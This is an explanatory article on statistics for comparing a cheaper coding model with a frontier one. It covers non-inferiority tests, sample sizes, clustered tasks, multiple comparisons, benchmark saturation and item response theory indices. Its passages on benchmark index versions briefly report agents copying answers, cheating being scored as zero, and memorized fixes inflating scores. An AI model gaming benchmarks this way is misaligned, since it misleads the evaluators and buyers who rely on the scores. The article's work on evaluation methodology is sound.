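This corresponds to a p-value of 0.27, meaning that two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 27% of the time. An exact calculation with coin-toss probabilities gives 0.36. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found that the exact calculation is too cautious and that a variant called mid-p, which gives 0.28 here, works better. All three values are far above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the difference is not statistically significant.

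### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "close"

The team's interval extends from the cheaper model being three points better to it being eleven points worse. The test failed to rule out a gap of zero, but this doesn't mean that the models perform equally well.

A smaller trial makes this failure more likely. Suppose the team had used only 15 tasks, and the frontier model had solved three that the cheaper one failed, while the cheaper one had solved none that the frontier model failed. The gap would be 20 points, but it wouldn't be statistically significant. If a nonsignificant gap counted as proof that the models were equal, a company could make its cheaper model more likely to pass by testing it on fewer tasks.

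Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, reports that six setups of a coding agent solved between 37 and 44 of the same 70 tasks, a range of ten percentage points. Statistical tests detected no difference between any two setups. Nguyen doesn't conclude that the setups are equal, and notes that none of the experiments was large enough to show this.

Many companies make this kind of claim about compressed models, which store their weights less precisely so that they cost less to run. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None of the claims came with a margin set in advance or with the item-by-item results a reader would need to check it.

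Singh also compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 pairings of a model and a test. In the typical pairing, the two models disagreed on 12.0% of items, but their scores differed by only 2.2 points because most of the changes canceled out. In 128 of the 145 pairings with identical scores, the models still got different items right. In about 71% of all pairings, there was too little evidence to show either that the scores differed or that they were within two points of each other.

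These were mostly question-and-answer tests, and a compressed model is nearly a copy of its original. The results of a cheaper coding model and a frontier model will often disagree more, so showing that the two are close should take even more tasks.

### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the models are close. It starts from the assumption that the cheaper model is worse by at least the margin m, and asks whether the results rule this out. Drug trials use the same method to check that a new treatment isn't unacceptably worse than an old one, as *Through the looking glass* describes. The cheaper model passes if

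gap + 1.645 × standard error < m

The left side is the upper bound on the gap. The factor 1.645 sets the error rate at 5%, so a cheaper model that is truly worse by exactly m would pass one time in twenty. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a stricter test that uses 1.96, the factor for the ordinary 95% interval, and allows an error rate of 2.5%.

On the first attempts, the team's upper bound on the gap is 4.0 + 1.645 × 3.6, or about 10 points. This is above the eight-point margin, so the model doesn't pass. But the data are also consistent with a gap of zero, so the team can't yet tell whether the model is too weak.

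These formulas use a normal approximation, which can make small trials look more precise than they are. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* against using it with fewer than a few hundred items. The team can check its effect by adding half a task to each of the four cells in its table, a standard correction for small samples. The bound stays at about 10 points, so the result here doesn't depend on the approximation.

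The tester has to set the margin before seeing the results, because almost any result can pass if the margin is chosen afterwards. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested compressed models on 542 coding tasks with a margin of three points, which it says was chosen after seeing the data. One compression format passed easily for the model with 3 billion parameters but failed for the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion, where the p-value was 0.051, just above the threshold. Both would have passed with a slightly wider margin.

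The margin should also reflect practical consequences, such as how much extra repair work the company can absorb. With the eight-point margin in this example, engineers could have to finish up to eight more failed tasks per hundred themselves.

An equivalence test is stricter because it must show that the cheaper model is neither worse nor better than the frontier model by as much as the margin. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one in each direction, and both must pass. An equivalence test is appropriate for supporting a claim that two models are interchangeable, but a buyer rarely needs one, because buyers don't mind if the cheaper model is better.

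### How many tasks a margin needs

Before the trial, the team can calculate how many tasks it needs. Suppose the models are truly equal, so the standard error of the gap is √(d/n). Luck will still produce some measured gap, but 80% of the time it will be below 0.842 standard errors. For the test to pass in those cases, the margin has to cover that gap plus the 1.645 standard errors the test adds. Solving for n gives

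n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m)²

A trial of this size has 80% power, so a cheaper model that is truly as good as the frontier model will pass 80% of the time. With d = 0.20 and one attempt per task, a margin of five points requires about 495 tasks. A benchmark with 132 tasks supports a margin of about 9.7 points, and one with 66 tasks supports about 13.7 points. Halving the margin requires four times as many tasks.

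The next table gives the smallest margin, in points, that some of the task sets mentioned so far can support with one attempt per task.

| Task set | Tasks | d = 0.10 | d = 0.20 | d = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench, February 2026 | 57 | 10.4 | 14.7 | 18.0 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 7.4 | 10.5 | 12.8 |
| The company's own tasks | 150 | 6.4 | 9.1 | 11.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
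| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 731 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.0 |

These are best cases because they assume the true gap is zero. If the cheaper model is really two points worse, a five-point margin leaves three points for random variation, and the number of tasks needed rises from 495 to about 1,370. If the true gap equals the margin, no number of tasks is enough.

The number of tasks needed depends more on the discordance, or how often the two models disagree, than on how difficult the tasks are. In Singh's data, testing for a two-point margin takes 2,164 questions on MMLU, a broad exam-style test where compressed models disagreed with their originals on 14% of questions. It takes only 749 on GPQA, a harder science test where they disagreed on 4.8%. A team that doesn't know its discordance can estimate it from a small pilot on separate tasks.

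Singh presents the same formula as the sample size for an equivalence test, but it fits a non-inferiority test. An equivalence test can fail in two directions, so to pass 80% of the time when the models are equal, it can fail only 10% of the time in each. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula accounts for this and raises Singh's overall figure for a two-point margin from 1,855 items to about 2,570. With only 1,855 items, the equivalence test would have a power of 60%.

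Testers sometimes run only part of a benchmark to save money. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed finished results to see how many tasks were needed to reach the same decisions as the full benchmark about which of two agents was ahead. Huang allowed at most 5% wrong decisions in either direction and let up to a quarter of the comparisons stay unresolved. Under those limits, 15% of the tasks were enough for AppWorld, which tests agents that operate apps, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. Huang tested only agreement with the full benchmark, which is easier than showing how two agents compare on new tasks.

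### What repeated attempts add

With 150 tasks and one attempt at each, the team could expect to support a margin of only 9.1 points, which is why it planned five. Repeated attempts help by averaging out attempt luck:

variance of the gap = (V_gap + (V_frontier + V_cheaper) / K) / n

V_gap measures how much the models' true difference varies from task to task, and the other two terms are each model's attempt variance. If tasks account for 71% of the variation in each model's results, the lowest figure in *Continue or Restart?*, then attempts account for 0.136 of the total variance of 0.20. The remaining 0.064 is V_gap, which repeating attempts can't reduce.

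| Attempts per task, each model | Total attempts | Smallest margin with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 9.1 points |
| 2 | 600 | 7.4 points |
| 3 | 900 | 6.7 points |
| 5 | 1,500 | 6.1 points |
| 10 | 3,000 | 5.7 points |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.1 points |

The first few repeats of each task help a lot, but later ones help much less. Even unlimited attempts at these 150 tasks wouldn't support a five-point margin. Adding new tasks helps more than repeating old ones, and 1,500 attempts spread over 750 tasks would support a margin of 4.1 points. But an engineer has to spend time preparing each new task, whereas repeats need only computing.

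The same limit applies to public benchmarks. *DeltaSelect* (2026) notes that DeepSWE uses four attempts per task and that the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five. Under the team's assumptions, DeepSWE's 113 tasks would support a margin of 7.3 points, and Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks a margin of 8.0. Opus 4.8 trailed Fable 5 by 1.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but the upper bound on that gap would be about 6.9 points. The bound would be lower if the two models disagree less than the team assumed, which may be the case when both score above 80%.

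After all five attempts, the company's frontier model has solved 471 of 750 and the cheaper one 450, or 62.8% and 60.0%. To analyze the results, the team follows the procedure in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026). It averages each model's attempts at a task, subtracts one average from the other, and works with the resulting 150 differences. Their mean is 2.8 points and their standard deviation is 30 points, so

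standard error = 30 / √150 = 2.4 points

upper bound = 2.8 + 1.645 × 2.4 = 6.8 points

The cheaper model now passes at the eight-point margin, though it would fail at five. If the team had treated the 750 pairs of attempts as independent, it would have got a bound of about 5.5 points, which is too low because the results of five attempts at the same task are correlated.

The same reasoning applies to two tiers that DeepSeek sells, V4 Pro and V4 Flash. Kim and colleagues found a 4.2-point gap between them on the original prompts, based on three runs with run-to-run spreads of 0.6 and 1.7 points. If we treat those spreads as standard deviations and count only the variation between runs, the upper bound on the gap is 5.9 points. Accounting for the choice of tasks would raise that bound, so these results don't show that Flash is within five points of Pro.

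### Tasks from the same repository

The calculation so far treats the 150 tasks as independent, but tasks from one repository share code, conventions and tests. A model that handles one of them well will probably handle others well too. Fifteen tasks from one repository therefore provide less information than fifteen tasks from different repositories.

The company's gap varies widely between its ten repositories: 20.0, 14.7, 10.7, 8.0, 5.3, 1.3, −2.7, −4.0, −9.3 and −16.0 points. The average is still 2.8, because each repository has the same number of tasks. But if the team treats these as ten measurements instead of 150, the standard error rises from 2.4 to 3.5 points. With so few measurements, the multiplier also rises, from 1.645 to 1.833, so the upper bound becomes 9.2 points and the cheaper model no longer passes.

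The right result depends on what the team wants to claim. If it will use the model only in these ten repositories, in similar proportions, it doesn't need to allow for other repositories, and the bound of 6.8 points applies. If it wants to recommend the model for the rest of the company's code, the bound is 9.2 points, and it has not shown that the model is good enough. Tasks from more repositories would help support this broader claim, but more attempts would barely help.

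Clustering is also a problem for SWE-bench Verified, since nearly half its tasks come from Django. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) resampled the benchmark's results and looked at the leading group, meaning the models too close to the top to rank. Resampling with the mix of repositories fixed changed the group's size by at most one model, while resampling whole repositories changed it substantially more.

A strict analysis by repository can make even a large difference uncertain. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compared two setups of a Qwen3.6 model on tasks from eleven SWE-bench Verified repositories. One setup's solve rate was 17.2 percentage points higher. That setup did better in six repositories and tied in the other five. A test that counted only which setup did better in each repository gave a p-value of 0.0625 after correction for multiple tests, just short of significance.

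For larger benchmarks, Miller gives a formula for clustered standard errors that also works when repositories differ in size. On one reading test, where many questions share a passage, it made the standard error three times as large. But such methods need a reasonable number of clusters. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) warns that resampling whole projects can't make up for having very few projects.

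### Testing several models at once

Suppose the company had tested four cheaper models and kept the one with the best result. Each test has a 5% chance of passing a model that is worse by exactly the margin. If all four models were that weak and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be

1 − 0.95⁴ = 19%

Holm's correction prevents this by requiring stronger evidence. With four tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 / 4, or 0.0125. If it is, the next smallest has to be below 0.05 / 3, and so on until one fails. On the ten-repository claim, the company's cheaper model is 5.2 points inside the margin, or 2.1 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.017. That is below the 0.05 threshold that applies if the model was the only candidate, but above the 0.0125 threshold that applies if it had the best result of four.

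Leaderboards involve many more comparisons. *UserSWE* (2026) tested eleven agents on the same 72 tasks, which makes 55 pairs. After correction for multiple comparisons, only five pairs differed significantly in the share of tasks they solved. A more detailed score separated 17 pairs on the same tasks, because it recorded more than whether each task was solved. The leaderboard order of the other pairs could easily be due to chance.

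The winner's score also tends to be too high, because the model that comes first has usually had some good luck. The safest remedy is to retest the winner on new tasks. Nguyen did this with three changes to a small coding agent, each of which had first beaten the existing version by 1.0 to 6.2 points. On new tasks, two scored 0.35 and 0.39 points below the existing version. The third scored 4.1 points higher, but its p-value of 0.04 exceeded the 0.025 threshold Nguyen had set in advance, so none of the three passed.

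Checking the results repeatedly has a similar effect. If the company had checked the results after each round of attempts and stopped as soon as the cheaper model passed, a weak model would have had up to five chances to pass by luck. The company instead fixed the number of attempts before the trial and based its decision on all of them.

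## Saturation and tasks that fail to separate models

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Even a large number of tasks reveals little about how two models differ if both solve nearly all of them. The frontier model's lead can't exceed the cheaper model's failure rate. If the cheaper model solves 96% of the tasks, even a perfect frontier model leads by only four points. Because of this ceiling effect, the cheaper model is within a five-point margin however much weaker it is on harder tasks.

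The highest achievable score on a benchmark may be below 100% because some tasks are broken. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the dataset. Four months later, Anthropic reported a score of 95.5%, so the achievable maximum was well above 81%, although memorized fixes may have raised Anthropic's score.

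### One pair of models on four tests

Mythos 5 got that score. Anthropic compared it with Opus 4.8 in June. Opus cost half as much per token, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The table compares the two models on four tests. For FrontierCode Diamond, the 50 hardest FrontierCode tasks, it uses the score of Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.

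| Benchmark | Mythos 5 or Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Gap in points | Failure ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 88.6% | 6.9 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 82.7% | 5.3 | 1.4 | 0.43 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 69.2% | 11.1 | 1.6 | 0.60 |
| FrontierCode Diamond | 29.3% | 13.4% | 15.9 | 1.2 | 0.99 |

Anthropic reports 82.7% for Opus 4.8, while the Terminal-Bench team reports 78.9%. Anthropic's figure is better for comparing Opus with Mythos because Anthropic ran both models in the same harness.

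The failure ratio is the cheaper model's failure rate divided by the frontier model's. The log-odds gap compares each model's odds of success, meaning its successes per failure. If p is the frontier model's score and q the cheaper model's,

log-odds gap = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

On SWE-bench Verified, Mythos solves 21.2 tasks for each one it fails, and Opus solves 7.8. Mythos's odds of solving a task are 2.73 times as high, which is a log-odds gap of 1.00 (the natural logarithm of 2.73). FrontierCode scores also include some credit for quality, but the plain pass rates on Diamond (30.2% and 14.5%) give a similar gap of 0.94.

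The three measures give different results for where the models differ most. The lead in points on FrontierCode Diamond is more than twice the lead on SWE-bench Verified, but the failure ratio shows the largest difference on SWE-bench Verified and the smallest on Diamond. The log-odds differences on these two benchmarks are almost equal.

A buyer can use the difference in percentage points to estimate how many more tasks will fail. On work like SWE-bench Verified, switching from Mythos to Opus raises failures from 4.5 to 11.4 per hundred tasks, or about seven more. The failure ratio is more useful when people have to deal with each failure, because it shows how much their workload would grow. In this case, they would have 2.5 times as much repair work. On very hard tasks, where both models mostly fail, the ratio of successes is more informative. For example, Fable passes about twice as many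 Diamond tasks as Opus.

Log-odds are best for comparing score gaps on tests of different difficulty, because they account for how little scores can differ near 0% and 100%. Scores of 95.5% and 88.6% differ by 1.00 in log-odds, as would scores of 73% and 50% on a test of medium difficulty.

The failure ratio and the log-odds gap become unreliable when scores are near the ceiling. If 2% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks are impossible to pass, excluding them would raise the ratio of Opus's failures to Mythos's from 2.5 to 3.8 and the log-odds gap from 1.00 to 1.40, but would hardly change the gap in percentage points.

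Anthropic says Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex. The gaps in points fit that claim, but the gap in log-odds is as large on SWE-bench Verified, where most tasks are small, as it is on Diamond. Memorized fixes could have inflated the gap on SWE-bench Verified, and effort levels differed between the tests. Comparing easier and harder tasks from the same benchmark avoids some of these problems.

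### Which tasks create the gap

With one attempt per task, tasks that both models solve or both fail add nothing to the difference between their scores:

gap = (tasks only the frontier model solves − tasks only the cheaper model solves) / all tasks

FrontierCode shows how this depends on difficulty. Lu and colleagues report scores for three nested sets, Extended (150 tasks), Main (the 100 hardest) and Diamond (the 50 hardest). Because the sets are nested, the score on each group of 50 can be calculated from these scores. For example, Opus 4.8 scores 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond, so it must average 2 × 34.3 − 13.4, or 55.2%, on the other 50 tasks in Main. The table compares Opus 4.8 with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Kimi's published scores are rounded, so its figures for the middle and easiest groups are approximate.

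| Tasks | Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 | Gap in points | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest 50 | 13.4% | 3.8% | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| Middle 50 | 55.2% | 28% | 27 | 1.1 |
| Easiest 50 | 86.8% | 79% | 8 | 0.6 |

Most of the gap comes from the middle group. Both models solve most of the easiest tasks and fail most of the hardest.

The tasks that best separate two models are harder when the models are stronger. Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 8.1 points on the middle 50 tasks and 15.9 on the hardest 50 (Diamond), and the log-odds gap rises from 0.34 to 0.99. This supports Anthropic's claim about complex tasks. However, if Cognition chose the hardest tasks partly because Opus 4.8 failed them, Diamond would exaggerate Fable's lead.

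Some tasks fail to separate models because they are too hard for all of them. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) tested 12 agents on a benchmark of 48 tasks based on computer science research, and found 16 tasks that no agent passed. A 15-point gap between two agents on the other 32 tasks would therefore shrink to ten points on the whole benchmark.

A test can also be saturated for the best models and still separate cheaper ones. On the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that the strongest systems fail fewer than 1% of tasks, while open-weight, smaller and cheaper systems score between 87.2% and 97.5%. With a five-point margin, the best of these would count as close to the frontier. But on the benchmark's Hard subset, the same group scores between 52.9% and 88.2%.

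### Agreement well below the ceiling

Models can agree on most tasks even when their scores are well below 100%. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where the top two agents each solve 396 of the 500 tasks (79%). Both solve 378 tasks, both fail 86, and each solves 18 that the other fails. The top ten agents all solve 285 tasks and all fail 51, so their results differ on only the remaining 164.

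Leaving out tasks that do little to separate agents makes gaps look larger without adding evidence. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top 30 agents on 209 tasks, the difference between first and last place grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. But McNemar's test, which already ignores tasks where both agents get the same result, still showed no significant difference between any agent and the one ranked just below it.

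Adding shared tasks has the opposite effect and can make a weak model pass a non-inferiority test. In the company's trial, 18 of the 150 first attempts succeeded only with the frontier model and 12 only with the cheaper one. Suppose the company had added 150 tasks so easy that both models solved them all. The gap would have fallen from four points to two, and its upper bound from about ten points to five:

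upper bound = 2.0 + 1.645 × √((0.10 − 0.02²) / 300) = 5.0 points

The cheaper model would then have passed at the eight-point margin, even though it had not improved. A company should therefore include easy tasks only in proportion to how often they occur in its own work.

Two benchmarks can show very different gaps between the same two models, even when neither benchmark is near its ceiling. Vrdoljak, Pigott and colleagues report that Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored within 0.9 points of each other on DeepSWE 1.1, at around 72%, but 34.8 points apart on the team's own benchmark, ExpertCrowd-SWE (67.3% against 32.5%). ExpertCrowd-SWE's partial credit doesn't explain the difference, because Opus also earned full credit far more often (26.6% of attempts against 3.0%). The two benchmarks use different harnesses, and the ExpertCrowd-SWE team selected tasks that were hard for frontier models.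 Even so, a buyer who saw only the DeepSWE scores could have concluded that the models were interchangeable.

Pass/fail grading can also hide differences within the tasks that both models solve. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 measure a quantity, such as running time, but record only whether it meets a threshold. They reran 13 of these tasks and kept the measurements. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were statistically tied on passes. On one task, speeding up a financial calculation, all three passed every time, but Opus's typical solution was 10.9 times as fast as the starting code, while the others' was 1.3 times as fast. Each model made only three attempts per task, so this result is better evidence about that task than about the models in general. Keeping the measurements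 also can't help with most bug fixes. Dong and colleagues found no such threshold in the 30 tasks they sampled from SWE-bench Verified.

### From FrontierCode 1.1 to 2.0

In October 2026, Cognition published scores for eight models on two versions of FrontierCode, with each model at its best effort level. The gaps below are Opus 5.5's lead over each of the other models.

| Model | Score on 1.1 | Score on 2.0 | Gap on 1.1 | Gap on 2.0 | Log-odds gap on 1.1 | Log-odds gap on 2.0 |
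|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 4.6 | 21.6 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 7.0 | 16.9 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 7.1 | 19.2 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 7.6 | 21.2 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 10.4 | 27.8 | 0.42 | 1.36 |
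| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 10.7 | 26.2 | 0.43 | 1.25 |

SWE-2, Cognition's own model, was within five points of Opus 5.5 on version 1.1 but trailed it by 21.6 points on version 2.0. Version 1.1 was far from saturated, since the best score was 54.6%.

Most of these changes are unlikely to be due to chance. Epoch AI notes that the Main set of version 1.1 has 100 tasks and version 2.0 has 132. If the models' differences vary from task to task as much as they did in the company's trial, the change in the gap between two models from one version to the next has a standard error of about four points. Opus's lead over DeepSeek grew by 15.5 points, almost four standard errors, while its lead over Astra grew by only 1.4 points, which could easily be chance.

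The log-odds gap between Opus and DeepSeek also rose, from 0.43 to 1.25, so the percentage scale doesn't explain the growth either. If the new version had reduced both models' odds of success by the same factor, DeepSeek would have scored about 35% instead of 19.3%.

Stricter grading must have played some part, since version 2.0 has 43% more blockers. But adding equally difficult blockers would hardly have changed the gap. Suppose a patch must pass k independent checks and a model passes each with probability r, so it succeeds with probability r^k. Increasing k by 43% would lower Opus from 54.6% to 42.1% and DeepSeek from 43.9% to 30.8%, widening the gap from 10.7 to 11.3 points. The actual gap was 26.2 points, so DeepSeek must be much worse than Opus at something specific to the new tasks or checks.

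One possibility is that DeepSeek struggles with larger changes. Compared with version 1.1, the average reference solution in version 2.0 changes about two-thirds more files and nearly twice as many lines, in codebases that are a quarter larger. The results for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on FrontierCode's harder tasks suggest that a stronger model's advantage can grow with difficulty.

Version 2.0 also tests different skills. It emphasizes unstated requirements and covers more kinds of work, including security patches and performance improvements. DeepSeek does badly on ExpertCrowd-SWE too, where requests are short and some depend on conventions that the agent has to find in the code. This is some independent evidence that the difference in skills helps explain DeepSeek's poor result on version 2.0.

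Developers may also have tuned their models to tasks like those in the older version. *SWE-2 Models by Cognition* (LLM Reference, 2026) reports that Cognition trained SWE-2 from Kimi K3, so comparing the two models partly tests this. SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3 grew from 5.8 points on version 1.1 to 6.2 on version 2.0, or from 0.23 to 0.38 in log-odds. It should have shrunk if Cognition's training had mainly taught SWE-2 to do well on version 1.1. SWE-2's large drop therefore looks more like a weakness it shares with Kimi K3 than the result of Cognition's tuning. This doesn't rule out tuning by Moonshot AI or other developers.

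Larger tasks and the need to infer requirements are the most plausible causes, but Cognition changed both at once, so we can't tell from its scores how much each contributed. Regrading the saved version 2.0 patches without the checks for unstated requirements would help separate the two. If DeepSeek remained far behind, the size or type of the tasks would be the more likely cause.

### Eight versions of an index in seven months

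Testers often respond to saturation by replacing the test. Artificial Analysis lists these changes to its Coding Agent Index, which averages three benchmarks:

| Version | Introduced in 2026 | Changing code | Using the command line | Answering questions about code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May | Hard subset of SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-Atlas-QnA |
| 1.1 | June | DeepSWE 1.0 | No change | No change |
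| 1.2 | July | No change | No change | All-or-nothing grading |
| 1.3 | July | No change | No change | Adjusted pass/fail rule |
| 1.4 | August | No change | Terminal-Bench 2.1, with zero for cheating | No change |
| 1.5 | September | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Grading matched to Scale AI's method |
| 2.0 | October | FrontierCode 1.1 | No change | GPT-6 Luna as judge, 127 criteria reworded |
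| 2.1 | November | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | No change |

Artificial Analysis made some of these changes for reasons other than saturation. It dropped SWE-bench Pro because agents were copying answers, and some updates corrected grading errors. By November it had replaced or regraded every part of the original index, so a score of 60 in May doesn't represent the same ability as a 60 in November.

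The gap between two models can change just as much when neither model changes. FrontierCode makes up a third of the index. If Artificial Analysis got the same FrontierCode scores as Cognition, replacing version 1.1 with 2.0 would by itself have widened Opus 5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by (26.2 − 10.7) / 3, or 5.2 index points. Someone comparing the October and November indexes could have mistaken this for DeepSeek falling further behind.

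Dong and colleagues examined 57 reports that seven developers published with their leading models between 2024 and 2026. Only about a third of a typical report's agent results used the same benchmark, version, set of tasks and harness as the developer's previous report. These changes make it hard to measure how many months a cheaper model lags behind the frontier. A test introduced in October can't show when a frontier model first reached a given score unless someone also runs older models on it.

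A harder test can also fail to separate cheaper models. Dong and colleagues showed this with ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests that gives each entry a numerical score. When a model only had to beat the median human to pass a contest, the ten best recent models were statistically indistinguishable. Requiring a model to match the contest winner separated the ten into two groups, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every contest. Scoring how far each model got, including beyond the median human, separated the ten into three groups, and no older model scored zero.

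Testers can keep scores somewhat comparable across benchmark versions by saving the agents' output. For Terminal-Bench 4.1, Artificial Analysis regraded the saved output from version 4.0, because only the graders had changed. When the tasks change too, testers can run a few older agents on both versions to estimate how the scores correspond. Dong and colleagues tried this by splitting ALE-Bench into an older half and a harder, newer half. With three agents run on both halves, the accuracy was within one to three points of what they got by rerunning every older model.

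## Comparing models across many benchmarks and in months

Two models can be nearly tied on one benchmark and 35 points apart on another, so testers often combine several benchmark scores into one number. This makes models easier to compare, but models with similar combined scores can still differ greatly in coding.

### The plain average

Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index gives a third of the weight to each of three tests. These are the components of version 2.1:

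| Test | Tasks | What the agent does | Effect of one task on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | Changes code in open-source projects | 0.25 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | Completes jobs through the command line | 0.51 points |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 124 | Answers questions about how code behaves | 0.27 points |

Each Terminal-Bench task counts twice as much as a FrontierCode task, only because Terminal-Bench has half as many tasks. SWE-Atlas-QnA requires no code changes, and an agent that alters the project's files fails the task. An answer must also meet all of the roughly ten criteria for its question.

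An average across benchmarks can hide a large gap on one of them. Fable 5.2 at high effort leads Sonnet 5.5 at max by ten points on FrontierCode but trails it by two on Terminal-Bench and, as the index scores imply, by about two on the questions. Fable's overall lead is therefore only about two points, or (10 − 2 − 2) / 3. For a company that wants code it can merge, the ten-point gap is more relevant.

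Comparing averages also requires results for every model on every test. Suppose a frontier model scores 80%, 70% and 30% on three tests, for an average of 60%. A cheaper model scores 75% and 65% on the first two and has no result for the third, which is the hardest. Its average is 70%, although it scored lower than the frontier model on both tests.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, developed for educational testing, can compare students who took different exams. It estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each student. For AI models, the chance that model i solves task j is

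P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ_i − b_j)))

Here θ_i is the model's ability and b_j is the task's difficulty, both on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination, a_j, measures how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. The log-odds of success are a_j(θ_i − b_j), so the formula extends the log-odds comparison used earlier for saturated tests.

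In this invented example, the frontier model has an ability of 1.5 and the cheaper model 0.5.

| Task | Difficulty b | Discrimination a | Frontier model's chance | Cheaper model's chance | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | 1 | 95% | 88% | 7 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 62% | 38% | 24 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 73% | 27% | 46 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 8% | 3% | 5 |

The difference in ability is always one unit, but the gap ranges from 5 to 46 points.

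In practice, testers know only which tasks each model passed. A computer program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make those results most likely. Once it has values for the tasks, a model's best-fitting ability is the θ at which

Σ a_j × P_j = Σ a_j × result_j, where each result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail

Suppose one model passes only tasks A and B. The right side is 1 + 1 = 2, and the left side equals 2 when θ is about 0.6. Another model passes only A and C, so the right side is 1 + 2 = 3 and θ is about 1.4. Both models passed half the tasks, but the second gets a higher estimate because C separates strong models from weak ones more sharply than B does. Four tasks are far too few for a reliable estimate.

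A comment on *A benchmark is a sensor* points to a related idea, item information, which is how precisely a task measures the ability of a model at a given level. It equals a² × P × (1 − P). For a model with an ability of 1, task C provides 1.0 units of information and task A about 0.07, so about 14 tasks like A provide as much information as one like C.

Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as enough tests or models overlap to connect the results. If a cheaper model skips a hard test, the program can still estimate its ability from the tests it took, accounting for how difficult each one is.

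### CAISI's scale

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is separate from the nonprofit CAIS, uses a simpler version in which every task has the same discrimination. It reports ability in points similar to chess Elo ratings. A model with a 400-point lead over another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) put that model at 800 points, GPT-5.4 mini at 749, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek means its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance.

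Such a large lead can still produce a small gap on a benchmark. Suppose both models always solve 60% of the tasks and always fail another 20%. On the remaining 20%, DeepSeek succeeds half the time and GPT-5.5 succeeds 93% of the time. Their total scores are then 70% and about 79%, a gap of nine points.

CAISI gives equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Coding therefore directly accounts for only a fifth of the weight, so two models with similar overall scores can still differ greatly in coding ability.

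### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, so it needs only each model's total score on each one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach behind its index. The current formula, given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch rates a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%. It also gives a 90% interval for every model except the two fixed ones, which reflects noise in benchmark scores and uncertainty about each benchmark's difficulty and slope.

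Epoch gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, 0.21 compared with 0.08. When a model's capability rises from 145 to 150, its expected score rises from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A five-point difference on the index therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed gap in benchmark scores.

### How a common scale hides a coding gap

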